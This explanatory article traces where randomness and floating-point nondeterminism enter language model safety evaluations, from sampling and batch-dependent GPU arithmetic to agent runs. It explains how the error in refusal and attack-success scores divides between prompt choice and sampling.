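# Where randomness enters a language model pipeline, and which safety results survive it

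## Where does randomness enter between a prompt and a safety score?

A large language model is a computer program that continues a text one small piece at a time. Developers, governments and academic researchers test such models for safety by sending them harmful requests, labelling the answers and reporting a percentage. That percentage can vary when the test is repeated, though people tend to quote it as a fixed fact about the model. Some steps in the test draw random numbers, and others give slightly different results depending on the hardware and server load, but many give exactly the same result every time.

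Most published results are one of two percentages. The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) defines the attack success rate as the fraction of attacks that a judge decides drew out undesirable behaviour. The judge is the person, rule or second language model that labels each answer. Some safety work uses a probe instead of the model's answers. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to detect a property, such as deception, from the model's internal numbers while it processes a text.

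Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, ran a fairly typical test using 876 harmful requests from two public collections, AdvBench and HarmBench. Four open models with between 7 and 12 billion parameters each answered every request 20 times, once for each combination of four temperatures and five seeds (temperature and seed are settings that control randomness), giving 70,080 answers. A language model then labelled each answer as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Each request goes through the same sequence of steps.

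### From a prompt to a list of probabilities

The first step, tokenisation, uses no random numbers. The software splits the request into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and looks up each token's number in a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands of entries.

Next comes the forward pass, the computation that turns those tokens into scores for every possible next token. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, take it apart piece by piece. Each layer of the model produces a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each position in the text, and a mechanism called attention lets each position draw on the ones before it. At the end, the model compares the vector at the last position, *h*, with a learned vector *w* for each token in the vocabulary and adds a learned constant *b*:

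$$z_i = w_i \cdot h + b_i$$

The result *z* is the token's logit, its raw score. In Hydari and Iqbal's toy customer-service example, *h* is (1.0, 0.5). The option to look up an order has the vector (2.0, 1.0) and no constant, so its logit is 2.0 × 1.0 + 1.0 × 0.5 = 2.5. The option to deny the request has a logit of −1.0. A real model does the same multiplication and addition with far longer vectors.

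None of this uses random numbers. Training has already fixed the weights, and dropout, the one common component that behaves randomly, is off. Dropout zeroes some of a layer's numbers at random so that the model doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. According to PyTorch's *Dropout*, a page in the manual of a widely used software library for neural networks, it does this only during training and passes its input through unchanged in evaluation. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few specialised sub-networks, don't add randomness either, because, as Hydari and Iqbal point out, they compute the route from the data.

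The forward pass is therefore seed-invariant, meaning that a new seed cannot change its result, because nothing in the computation uses the seed. If a safety researcher feeds a model a fixed text, such as a harmful request followed by an answer written in advance, the activations at every position and the log-probability of every token (the logarithm of the probability that the model gives it) do not depend on the seed, so there is no reason to repeat the measurement with different seeds. The same numbers can still vary because of rounding. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) repeated prompts 50 times alongside varying other prompts and found that token probabilities between about 0.2 and 0.8 shifted noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 hardly changed.

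### Drawing a token

Logits can be negative and don't add up to anything in particular, so the software converts them into probabilities with a function called softmax. The temperature *T* enters here:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A low temperature concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring token, while a high temperature spreads it more evenly. Softmax itself involves no randomness.

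The decoder, the part of the software that picks the next token, gets the random number for its choice from a pseudo-random number generator. This is an algorithm whose output behaves like a series of random draws but depends entirely on its starting point. The seed sets that starting point, so the same seed gives the same numbers in the same order.

If three tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at temperature 1, they can be placed on a line from 0 to 1. The first token covers 0 to 0.6, the second 0.6 to 0.9, and the third 0.9 to 1. If the random number generator produces 0.7, the decoder picks the second token because 0.7 falls in its range.

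Halving the temperature to 0.5 doubles every logit inside the exponential, which squares the probabilities and then rescales them. The squares are 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, and dividing them by their sum, 0.46, gives about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. The first token now covers everything up to 0.78, so the decoder picks it with the same random number, 0.7.

If the first token opens a refusal and the second is "Sure", the same model, prompt and random number produce a refusal at one temperature and the start of a compliant answer at the other. Raising the temperature mostly affects the unlikely tokens. At temperature 2 the three probabilities are about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19, so the least likely token, which almost never appeared at 0.5, appears about one time in five.

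Temperature zero would mean dividing by zero, so software treats it as a special case and takes the token with the highest score, which is called greedy decoding. Greedy decoding draws no random number, and a fixed rule, usually choosing the lowest token ID, settles exact ties. Two other common settings, top-k and top-p, discard the less likely tokens and then draw at random from the rest, so the seed still matters.

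How much control an evaluator has over the seed depends on the software. vLLM, a popular program for running open models, has a default seed of 0, and vLLM's *Reproducibility* page notes that results therefore stay consistent from run to run even above temperature zero. A team that restarts vLLM, repeats its test at temperature 1 and gets the same refusals may only have replayed the same random numbers, which is no evidence that the refusals are stable. With commercial models, evaluators often can't set the seed. UK AISI's *Options*, a manual page for Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, lists a seed setting only for OpenAI, Google, Groq, Mistral, Hugging Face and vLLM. Anthropic is not on that list, so someone testing Claude through Inspect can repeat a run but can't set a seed to replay it.

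The decoder appends each chosen token to the text, and the model runs another forward pass on the longer text, until the answer ends. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10<sup>94</sup> different continuations of only 20 tokens. Each token becomes part of the input for all the later ones, so an unlucky draw for the first word can change the whole answer.

So the distinction that matters for safety research is between fixed text and generated text. Any measurement on text the model sampled can vary with the seed, including measurements that seem to depend only on the model's internals. When a deception probe is run on a model's own sampled answer, the probe's computation does not depend on the seed, but its input does, so its reading varies. On a fixed transcript, the same probe's reading does not vary with the seed.

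Two runs can diverge in more ways when the model acts as an agent with tools such as web search or a code interpreter. A single different token can change a search query and therefore the documents it returns. Web pages and databases can also change between runs, and fixing the random seed doesn't prevent that.

### From an answer to a score

Chouldechova and colleagues write the judge as a function that takes a prompt and a response and returns 0 or 1. If the judge is a list of phrases such as "I can't help", the label on a stored answer never changes. If the judge is a language model, as it usually is in large tests, the whole pipeline runs a second time, with the judge's own forward pass, decoder, temperature and server. A judge that samples its verdict can label the same answer differently on different runs.

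The choice of judge and scoring rule isn't random, but it can also change the score substantially. In Larsen's data, Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, refused 78.5% of the time and gave partial answers 14.4% of the time, leaving 7.1% for full compliance. Counting partial answers as failures triples the failure rate to 21.5%. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) reports that when eight ways of judging harmfulness were applied to the same outputs, the choice of judge and cutoff could change the attack success rate and, in one case, which of two models looked more robust.

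The last step is averaging over prompts, which is simple arithmetic, but the number of draws in the average matters. Inspect runs each prompt once by default, so each prompt contributes a single draw. If the evaluator repeats prompts, they also have to choose how to combine the results. The mean estimates how often an attack works, while the maximum records whether it worked in any of the tries and so can't fall as tries are added.

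### What happened before the prompt arrived

Training uses random numbers to set the initial weights, to order the data, and to apply dropout if the developer uses it. Fixing every seed does not guarantee the same model. Training needs a backward pass, which computes how to adjust each weight, and some fast versions of it add up numbers in whatever order the processor's cores finish. PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026) lists four implementations of attention. All four are deterministic in the forward pass, but three are nondeterministic by default in the backward pass. PyTorch has a setting that enforces deterministic methods, which are often slower.

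Once the developer saves the weights, the outcome of all of that randomness is fixed for every later test of the model, so sampling more answers cannot reveal it. This matters most for claims about training methods. Suppose a researcher fine-tunes a model (trains it further on a small extra set of data) and finds that it has become more compliant. Sampling ten thousand answers will give a very precise estimate of that one model's compliance, but it won't show whether repeating the fine-tuning would give the same result.

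Fitting a probe takes much less training and may involve no randomness. A common choice is logistic regression, a standard method for separating two classes. scikit-learn's *sklearn.linear_model.LogisticRegression*, the manual page for a widely used implementation, explains that only the sag, saga and liblinear solvers use the random seed, to shuffle the data. The default solver, lbfgs, does not use it, so two researchers who fit a default probe to the same stored activations should get the same probe, whatever their seeds. Randomness can still enter if they split their examples at random into training and test sets, or if the activations came from sampled answers.

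Three things, then, can differ between two runs of a safety test: the seed, the training run behind the model, and the serving stack, meaning the hardware, software, number format and batching rules under which the model runs. Changing one of them while the other two stay put has these effects:

| Result | New seed | New serving stack | New training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens of a fixed prompt | Same | Same | Same, if the tokeniser stays |
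| Logits, log-probabilities and activations on a fixed text | Same | Tiny changes | Different |
| Next token, greedy | Same | Same unless two tokens nearly tie | Can differ |
| Next token, sampled | Can differ | Can differ, but seldom | Can differ |
| Whole answer, greedy | Same | Can differ | Can differ |
| Whole answer, sampled | Can differ | Can differ | Can differ |
| Label on a stored answer, phrase list | Same | Same | Same |
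| Label on a stored answer, model as judge | Same only if the judge decodes greedily | Can differ | Same |
| Average of stored labels | Same | Same | Same |
| Probe fitted to fixed texts | Same with the default solver and a fixed data split | Tiny changes | Different |
| Probe reading on a fixed text | Same | Tiny changes | Different |
| Probe reading on the model's own sampled answer | Can differ | Can differ | Can differ |
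| The model's weights | Different, for a new training seed | Can differ, for new training hardware | Different |

### Four meanings of "the same"

Engineers and researchers use the word "deterministic" for at least four properties, and a pipeline can have one of them without the others.

Seed-invariance is the one that the forward pass and greedy decoding have: no random number goes in, so the seed is irrelevant.

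A computation is run-to-run deterministic if repeating it on the same inputs and hardware gives the same output to the last bit. Sampling can meet this definition even though it uses random numbers, provided the seed is fixed. Hydari and Iqbal supply a script that separately loads two copies of GPT-2, a small, old model, and samples text from each with the same seed on an ordinary processor. The two outputs should match token for token. Conversely, the backward pass in training can give different results on two runs even when it uses no random numbers.

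To save time, a server groups requests that arrive together into a batch and puts them through one forward pass. The server is batch-invariant if a request gets the same output whatever the size of its batch. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post from the AI company Thinking Machines, shows that repeatable calculations don't guarantee batch-invariance. Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a graphics processor (GPU) gave identical bits every time, but the first row of the result changed when the GPU calculated it without the other rows. A customer who controls only one request in a batch can therefore get unpredictable outputs from a server that would be perfectly repeatable for someone who controlled the whole batch.

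vLLM offers batch-invariance as an option, still in beta. The example requests in vLLM's *Batch Invariance* page set a temperature of 0.7 and a seed of 42 with the option switched on, and they need both. Batch-invariance holds the probabilities still, and the seed fixes the draw from them.

Identical results are even harder to get across different hardware. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran greedy decoding under 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size, and the same prompts produced different answers. PyTorch does not guarantee identical results across releases or platforms, even with identical seeds. vLLM guarantees them only when the hardware and vLLM version are the same.

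Setting the temperature to zero and fixing the seed removes only the random draw. Larsen ran each request five times at temperature zero. Greedy decoding ignores the seed, so the five runs should have agreed, but between 4.9% and 12.0% of requests, depending on the model, flipped, meaning that their label changed between runs. Larsen attributes this to a mixture of the judge's inconsistency and small numerical differences on the GPU. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the judge alone accounted for at least 9 of the 81 flips.

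## Why does the same prompt get different answers at temperature zero?

A model at temperature zero often gives different answers to the same prompt, though it should give only one. Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, Alibaba's large open model, at temperature zero, with a limit of 1,000 tokens per answer. The model produced 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, ending with "born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

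The explanation starts with rounding and ends with how busy the server was.

### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers store most fractional numbers in floating point, a format with a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent that sets the scale. The processor rounds after every addition, so the total can depend on the order of the additions.

In a format with three significant digits, the sum of 1,000, 4 and 4 depends on the order of addition. Adding from left to right gives 1,004 first, which rounds to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,004, which again rounds to 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 gives the exact total, 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

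This toy format is close to the one language models usually run in, BF16, a 16-bit format with between two and three decimal digits of precision. Yuan and colleagues give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0. In BF16, adding the two small numbers first gives about 1.008, while adding 1.0 before the 0.0027 gives exactly 1. In FP32, a 32-bit format, both orders give the same result.

Longer sums have more possible totals, depending on the order in which the terms are added and rounded. Thinking Machines took eight numbers of very different sizes whose true total is zero, added them in 10,000 random orders, and got 102 different totals. A forward pass contains a huge number of sums, many with thousands of terms.

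### Why a busy server adds in a different order

A GPU runs each operation in the forward pass with a small program called a kernel, which spreads the work over the GPU's cores, often more than a hundred of them. When the batch is large, each core can add up one request's numbers from start to finish. This would leave most of the GPU idle when the batch is small, because there are more cores than requests. A fast kernel then splits each request's sum over several cores and combines their subtotals.

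In the three-digit example, a single core adding from left to right gets 1,000. If one core holds the 1,000 while another adds the two 4s, the combined total is 1,010. The request is the same in both cases, and only the number of other requests has changed.

Thinking Machines identifies three operations in the forward pass where this happens.

Normalisation divides each activation vector by the root mean square of its entries, which requires summing thousands of squares. If the batch is large enough to fill the GPU, the kernel can give each vector its own core, and making the batch larger doesn't change the order of addition. The order changes when the batch is too small to fill the GPU and the kernel starts splitting vectors between cores.

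In matrix multiplication, every number in the output is a sum of products. The kernel cuts the output into tiles and gives each core a tile. Tiles of 128 by 128 cut an output of 1,024 by 1,024 into only 64 pieces, too few to occupy all of a GPU's cores, so the kernel may also split each sum across cores. Batch size can also change how the kernel uses tensor cores, circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers in one instruction. A kernel for a small batch may use an instruction for smaller blocks, and different instructions can add in different internal orders. For a single request, the fastest kernels usually don't use tensor cores.

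Attention is the hardest of the three to keep constant because it also sums over all the earlier positions in the text. During generation, each request adds one new token at a time, but that token may draw on thousands of earlier ones. The kernel divides these positions among cores, so 1,000 positions in four splits would be 250 per split. The number of splits depends on how much other work there is. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026), a paper on GPU kernels written by language models, gives example code that uses the batch size to calculate the number of splits. *Detent* (2026) reports that FlashAttention-3, a popular attention kernel, also sets its splits based on the batch.

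Models too big for one GPU require another sum, because several GPUs each compute part of a result and then add the parts together. According to *Detent*, the software for this step chooses its method based on how much data the GPUs send for the batch.

For most kernels, the size of the batch is the only thing about it that affects a request's result. *LLM-42* (2026), which proposes a way to make serving repeatable, notes that most kernels use the same order of addition for every request in a batch, so a request's position in the batch makes no difference. The wording of the other requests doesn't affect the result either.

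But the batch size changes constantly as requests arrive and finish. The server regroups them as it goes, so a request may share the GPU with two others for its first few tokens and with thirty for the next few. *Vosti* (2026) lists other routine shortcuts that can alter the arithmetic: servers split long prompts into chunks, reuse stored results for text they have already processed, and compute several candidate tokens at once. Thinking Machines gives an example with stored results, in which an attention kernel works in blocks of 32 positions and handles stored and new positions separately. If 80 positions are stored and 48 are new, the kernel needs three blocks for the stored positions and two for the new ones. If all 128 positions arrive together, it needs only four blocks in total, which changes the order of addition.

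The output therefore looks random to a customer who sends only one of the requests. Servers that use other kinds of processors have the same problem.

The best evidence for this account is that all 1,000 Feynman answers came out identical when Thinking Machines replaced the kernels with batch-invariant ones, which add in the same order whatever the batch size. Such kernels run more slowly, though *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a major model built on them with little loss of speed.

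### The older explanation

Before this, the usual explanation was that a GPU's cores finish in an unpredictable order. Suppose 100 cores each hold one term of a sum and add it to a shared total as soon as they are ready. The hardware operation for this, an atomic add, guarantees that every term is added, but not in any particular order. Running the same kernel twice on the same numbers could then give different totals. Yuan and colleagues present a version of this explanation in which the order is determined by the scheduling of threads, the parallel strands of a GPU program.

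Thinking Machines agrees that some kernels behave this way but rejects the explanation for the forward pass, which normally contains no atomic adds. A batch usually has enough requests to keep the cores busy without them. Otherwise, a kernel can, for example, split 100 terms into five groups of 20 and combine the five subtotals in a fixed order, which adds very little time. This fits the earlier finding that a repeated matrix multiplication gives the same bits every time. *LLM-42* also states that forward-pass kernels don't use atomic adds, while *God Does Not Play Dice* calls them uncommon.

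If the cores' finishing order caused the differences, a researcher who repeated exactly the same batch on a private GPU would still see answers change, and could do little about it. If batch size is the cause, repeating the same batch in the same way gives the same answers. Yuan and colleagues' measurements hold up under either explanation because the team deliberately changed the hardware and the batch size, both of which change the order of addition.

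### How a rounding error becomes a different word

Most rounding differences have no effect on the text, because the leading token is usually well ahead of the others. Suppose a change of batch moves each logit by at most *ε*. The leader can lose *ε* and the runner-up can gain *ε*, so the greedy choice can change only if the gap between them was no more than twice that:

$$z_1 - z_2 \le 2\varepsilon$$

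Yuan and colleagues report the probabilities at a point where two runs of the same prompt diverged. In one run, "know" had 49.75% and "have" had 43.91%. In the other, "have" had 46.65% and "know" had 46.64%. The difference between the two words' logits therefore changed by about 0.125 from one run to the other. Neighbouring BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so for logits of that size, a single rounding step could produce this change.

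The same shift matters much less when one token dominates. With only two candidates, softmax reduces to

$$p_1 = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_1 - z_2)}}$$

and widening the gap by 0.125 takes a probability of 50% to 53.1%, but a probability of 99% only to 99.1%. This is why Fu and colleagues saw large changes only in the middle of the range. When they looked at the logits themselves, these moved by similar amounts whether the token was likely or unlikely.

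Fu and colleagues also found similar results across four models from different companies, versions of Google's Gemma 3 from 270 million to 12 billion parameters, and four kinds of processor, including one from Huawei. Models seem to differ mainly in how often their top candidate tokens are nearly tied and in how long their answers are. Fu and colleagues suggest that an evaluator could therefore estimate how fragile an answer is from the token probabilities of a single run. This would take far less computation than running the prompt 50 times, but they did not test how well it works.

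Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *MarginGate*, measured how often batching changes the token a model picks. They ran five open models on two sets of maths problems and one of programming tasks, and compared each answer from a batch with a reference run that used batch-invariant kernels. They counted only positions where the preceding text was identical in both runs, because after the first difference the model is continuing a different text. Between 0.3% and 1.3% of tokens changed. For four of the five models, at least 94% of the changes were swaps between the top two candidates, and every change was among the top three.

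The fifth was a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. It fits the near-tie account less well, because only 70% of its flips involved the top two, and in about 10% the alternative wasn't in the top 50.

Even a flip rate below 1% can change most long answers, because each token is another chance for a flip. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, flipped on 0.48% of tokens in one of the maths sets. If flips were independent at that rate, a 100-token answer would have a 62% chance of staying unchanged, and a 500-token answer only 9%.

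Chu and colleagues' data suggest that long answers diverge because they contain more near-ties, with little sign that the arithmetic gets worse as the model writes. They tracked the numbers that attention stores for each position and found that the error stayed flat from token to token until the first flip, when it jumped by a factor of at least 12. Correcting only the flipped tokens, about one or two per answer, and their stored numbers made the whole text match the reference again. Yuan and colleagues give a different account, in which small errors accumulate from token to token.

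After one token changes, the model conditions every later token on the changed text. In the Feynman test, the outputs first split into only two groups. The other differences came from later near-ties between candidate tokens in each version of the text.

### Why a fixed seed doesn't help

Above temperature zero, fixing the seed fixes the random number, but the token probabilities can still change. Suppose the first token covers the range from 0 to 0.6 and the random number is 0.5995, so the decoder picks the first token. If a different batch lowers that token's probability to 0.599, the same random number falls in the second token's range, and the decoder picks the second token instead.

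Many programs, including vLLM, use a different method with the same weakness. As Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, describe it, the software draws a random number *g* for every token in the vocabulary, multiplies it by the temperature *T*, adds it to the token's logit, and takes the token with the highest total:

$$t = \arg\max_i \,(z_i + T g_i)$$

The random numbers come from the Gumbel distribution, which makes the probability of choosing each token exactly its softmax probability. Once the seed fixes every *g*, the sampler simply picks the token with the highest adjusted score. When two of these scores nearly tie, a rounding difference can change which token it picks.

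Karvonen and colleagues wanted to check whether a company is serving the model it advertises, so they recomputed the company's calculation with the same seed and found that more than 98% of tokens matched. That is enough to detect a wrong model, which produces far more mismatches, but it may not be enough to reproduce a whole answer. If each token had exactly a 98% chance of matching, the first 100 tokens would all match only about 13% of the time.

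In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) requested 1,000 answers to one prompt from OpenAI's 4o-mini, using the same seed each time. They arranged the answers in a tree that branches where answers diverge. About 95% of the points in the tree had a single continuation, and nearly all the rest had two. When they ran Llama 3.1 8B on their own machine with vLLM, 99.8% of points had a single continuation.

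The commercial figure probably overstates how repeatable the service was, because a stretch of text that only one answer reached can't branch. The comparison also used one prompt and two different models, so it can't quantify the server's effect. It does show that setting a seed on a shared service doesn't guarantee the same answer, and that a quiet private machine gives much more consistent answers.

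### Mixture-of-experts models

Near-ties also matter in the expert layers of a mixture-of-experts model. In each of these layers, a router scores the sub-networks, called experts, and selects the few with the highest scores. *Miles v0.1* (2026), a report on software for training models, gives the example of a token that goes to experts 2 and 7 in one program and to experts 2 and 8 in another, with the same weights but different kernels and precision. Because a different expert then contributes to the layer's output, a difference in the last digit of a score can change that output a lot. This can happen at any of these layers and for any token, even before the text itself has changed.

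The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes the same problem in a model that uses one expert per token, where it affects tokens near the boundary between two experts. Both reports compare the program that generates text with the one that trains on it. The mismatch between these programs is serious enough in training that *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) proposes recording which experts each token used during generation and reusing that choice in training. A different batch on one server is a smaller change, but it can still have this effect because it also changes the rounding. *Detent* notes that a common kernel for expert layers looks up its settings in a table based on the number of tokens in the batch.

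Some mixture-of-experts models also limit how many tokens each expert can take from a batch. *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts* (2024) describes a standard routing method that assigns the batch's tokens in order, each to its preferred expert, so tokens from other requests can fill an expert's limit first. In such a model, the content of other people's requests can change an answer. This would happen even with perfect arithmetic, so batch-invariant kernels alone would not prevent it.

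Some mixture-of-experts models run without a capacity limit. With batch-invariant kernels, the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-235B gave 1,000 identical answers to the Feynman prompt, so capacity limits seem to have played no part in that test.

### How far the differences grow

A different word in the output often doesn't change the score. To measure how much scores do change, Yuan and colleagues tested two reasoning models and two ordinary chat models, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on maths and programming problems with greedy decoding. They used all 12 combinations of two GPU types, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. They ran each combination in BF16, FP32 and FP16, a 16-bit format somewhat more precise than BF16. One of the reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, showed the largest effect. AIME'24 has 30 competition maths problems, and MATH500 has 500 easier ones.

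| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B across 12 settings | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bits for the digits after the leading one | 7 | 10 | 23 |
| Standard deviation of accuracy, AIME'24 | 9.15% | 5.74% | 0 |
| Standard deviation of accuracy, MATH500 | 1.04% | 1.12% | 0.12% |
| Average standard deviation of answer length, AIME'24 | 9,190 tokens | 5,990 tokens | 0 |
| MATH500 problems with differing answers | 99.6% | 86.0% | 5.8% |
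| Average position of the first difference, MATH500 | Token 65 | Token 395 | Token 1,826 |

The 9.15% standard deviation amounts to fewer than three problems, because the test has only 30 and each is worth 3.3 points. On MATH500, the wording of almost every answer varied across the 12 settings, but accuracy had a standard deviation of only about one point. Most of these changes didn't affect whether the answer was right, and those that did partly cancelled out over the 500 problems.

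The ordinary chat models varied less than the reasoning models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had a standard deviation of 1.71% on AIME'24 in BF16, and its answers varied in length by about 211 tokens. Reasoning models vary more partly because they write much more. Yuan and colleagues allowed them up to 32,768 tokens per answer, against 2,048 for the chat models. They also found that in reasoning models, the two most likely next tokens often had very close probabilities.

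FP32 removes most of the variation because its rounding errors are thousands of times smaller, so they change the outcome of far fewer near-ties. It doubles the memory and the running time, and it does not remove all of the variation, as the remaining 5.8% shows.

Two studies of batch size do not support a general rule that small or large batches are safer. Yuan and colleagues compared hardware set-ups at each batch size and found that token probabilities varied less with larger batches. Fu and colleagues stayed on one GPU, changed the accompanying prompts, and found that token probabilities varied more with larger batches.

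Changing the software can matter as much as changing the hardware. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, switched only the attention kernels in a serving program, and the text changed on 39% to 55% of prompts. Verma also cites a survey by Pape and colleagues in which one reasoning model's score on a set of school maths problems varied by 16.6 points across five serving programs. Some of that gap came from default settings that a user could correct, so rounding accounts for less than the full 16.6 points.

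Yuan and colleagues also tested sampling at a temperature of 0.7, but their evidence there is weaker. They averaged 16 runs of AIME'24 in each of six settings, and the reasoning model's average had a standard deviation of 1.7 points across the settings in BF16. They attribute this largely to numerical precision. But 16 runs of 30 problems give only 480 answers, and random sampling alone can produce a standard deviation of up to 2.3 points with that many. With 64 runs, the standard deviation fell to 0.4 points in BF16 and was higher, at 0.7, in FP32. Rounding may well change which answers the model samples, but these results don't show that it adds much to the uncertainty of an average.

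### When the model is an agent

Small differences can grow even more when the model runs as an agent. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured this in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, using 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems for an agent to fix. They combined three models with two scaffolds (the programs that give a model its tools and pass the results back), and ran each of the six agents ten times at its recommended temperature and ten times at temperature zero. Across these conditions, the gap between an agent's best and worst run ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points.

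Temperature zero didn't reduce the spread for any of the six agents. For Qwen3-32B in the simpler scaffold, the standard deviation was 0.7 points at the recommended temperature and 1.2 points at zero. Ten runs are too few to be sure the increase was real, but there is no sign of the drop expected if greedy decoding made agents repeatable.

Greedy decoding delayed the first difference between runs. For DeepSWE-preview, a model trained for programming, two runs typically diverged at token 5 at its recommended temperature and at token 56 at temperature zero. Both points fall within roughly the first 1% of a run. After that, the agent can open different files and try different fixes, and it matters little whether a random number or a rounding error caused the divergence.

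Qwen3-32B attempted the same task twice at temperature zero, a change to a component called Paginator in the web framework Django. The first 93 tokens of the two runs were identical. Then the model wrote "Let me search for the Paginator class" in one run and "Let me check the Django source code" in the other. In the first run, it searched a single file, put its fix in the wrong place and failed. In the second, it searched the whole directory, found the right place and solved the task. The runs split before the model had used a tool in either one, so a change in the agent's environment can't explain the split.

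Temperature zero can also change the average score. DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the tasks in the simpler scaffold at its recommended temperature of 1 but 20.4% at zero, a gap far larger than the spread between runs. Switching to greedy decoding lowered this agent's score by 11 points without making it more stable.

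## How is the error in a safety score divided among its sources?

Random draws and rounding can both affect a safety score by changing a prompt's label from one run to the next. The score also depends on which prompts the evaluator happened to pick, even if the model always gives the same answers. The law of total variance, a standard result in statistics, separates the error due to changing labels from the error due to the choice of prompts. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) applied it to a large collection of language model tests.

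### Splitting the variance

Suppose a judge labels an answer 1 if the model complied with a harmful request and 0 if it didn't. Let *p* be the chance that an answer to a given prompt gets a 1. *p* is close to 0 for some prompts and close to 1 for others.

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. For a single prompt, the label has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*), which is zero if the model always does the same thing and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when *p* is 0.5. The values of *p* also have a variance of their own, Var[*p*]. For one answer to one randomly chosen prompt, the two add up:

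$$\mathrm{Var}[\text{label}] = \mathrm{Var}[p] + \mathrm{E}[p(1-p)]$$

E means the average over prompts. The first term is the prompt variance and the second is the sampling variance. Wang calls these data variance and prediction variance, respectively.

If the evaluator collects *K* independent answers to each prompt and averages them, the sampling variance shrinks by a factor of *K*, because the random errors partly cancel. The prompt variance doesn't shrink, because all *K* answers are to the same prompt. Averaging over *n* independently chosen prompts then divides both terms by *n*:

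$$\mathrm{Var}[\text{score}] = \frac{1}{n}\left(\mathrm{Var}[p] + \frac{\mathrm{E}[p(1-p)]}{K}\right)$$

The square root of this is the standard error, the typical distance between the score and the value that an unlimited test would give.

In a hypothetical test of 200 prompts, half have *p* = 0.1 and half have *p* = 0.9. The average is 0.5 and every prompt is 0.4 away from it, so the prompt variance is 0.4² = 0.16. The sampling variance is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for both kinds of prompt. With one answer per prompt, the variance of the score is (0.16 + 0.09)/200, which gives a standard error of 3.5 percentage points. With ten answers per prompt, the variance is (0.16 + 0.009)/200, and the standard error falls to 2.9 points.

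If the evaluator reruns the same 200 prompts, the prompt variance no longer contributes to the error. With one answer per prompt, the remaining variance is 0.09/200, which gives a standard error of 2.1 points.

| Standard error, in points | 1 answer per prompt | 10 answers | Unlimited answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same 200 prompts again | 2.1 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 200 new prompts of the same kind | 3.5 | 2.9 | 2.8 |

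So 1,800 extra answers barely improve the second row. Collecting one answer to each of 2,000 different prompts instead would reduce the error to 1.1 points.

### Repeating a test and generalising from it

The first row of the table indicates whether running the same test again would give a similar score, and the second indicates whether the score would hold on new prompts. People often quote one as if it were the other.

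Wang gives an example with no sampling randomness. Two models answer 100 true-or-false questions, and one gets 50 right while the other gets 52. Every rerun gives the same scores. But if each model has an even chance of being right on a newly drawn question, a new set of 100 would typically move its score by about 5, so the gap of 2 is very weak evidence that one model is better. Likewise, a safety test run with greedy decoding and batch-invariant kernels would repeat perfectly, but its score would still depend on the choice of prompts.

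The narrower error is the right one when the goal concerns only the questions on the test. Wang's example is a driving theory test whose questions are public, where the goal is to know those questions. The narrower error also suits a developer checking whether an update has blocked 50 known attacks. A claim that a model refuses 95% of harmful requests is about requests in general, so it needs the wider error.

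A single run can't separate prompt variance from sampling variance. If 100 of 200 answers are harmful, every prompt might have a probability *p* = 0.5 of producing a harmful answer, and then a rerun's score has a standard error of 3.5 points. Or half the prompts might always produce a harmful answer and the others never, and then a rerun gives exactly the same score. With labels of 0 and 1, the two variances always add up to *m*(1 − *m*), where *m* is the average of *p*, so the total is the same however it is split between them.

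With at least two answers per prompt, the evaluator can estimate both parts. The observed success rates vary more than the true values of *p* because each comes from only a few answers, so their variance overstates the prompt variance. In the 200-prompt example with five answers each, it would be about 0.16 + 0.09/5 = 0.178 instead of 0.16. Wang subtracts this excess. The correction matters most when comparing two models, where the prompt variance can be small. On MATH500, omitting it gave errors of about 70% in the estimated prompt variance, even with 2,000 resampled questions.

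Many teams instead run the whole test a few times and report the standard deviation of the overall scores. This captures only the rerun error, and estimates it imprecisely. Wang simulated 100 questions with *p* = 0.5, each answered five times, and compared this method with one that uses the variation within each question. Both are right on average, but the estimate from overall scores had about 500 times the variance. It uses only five overall scores, while the other method uses 100 sets of five answers.

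Lowering the temperature can move error from sampling variance to prompt variance. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, Wang found that sampling variance was larger at a temperature of 0.8 and prompt variance was larger at 0.2, but the total was similar. An evaluator who saw steadier reruns at the lower temperature might think the test had become more precise, even though it was no better at predicting results on new questions.

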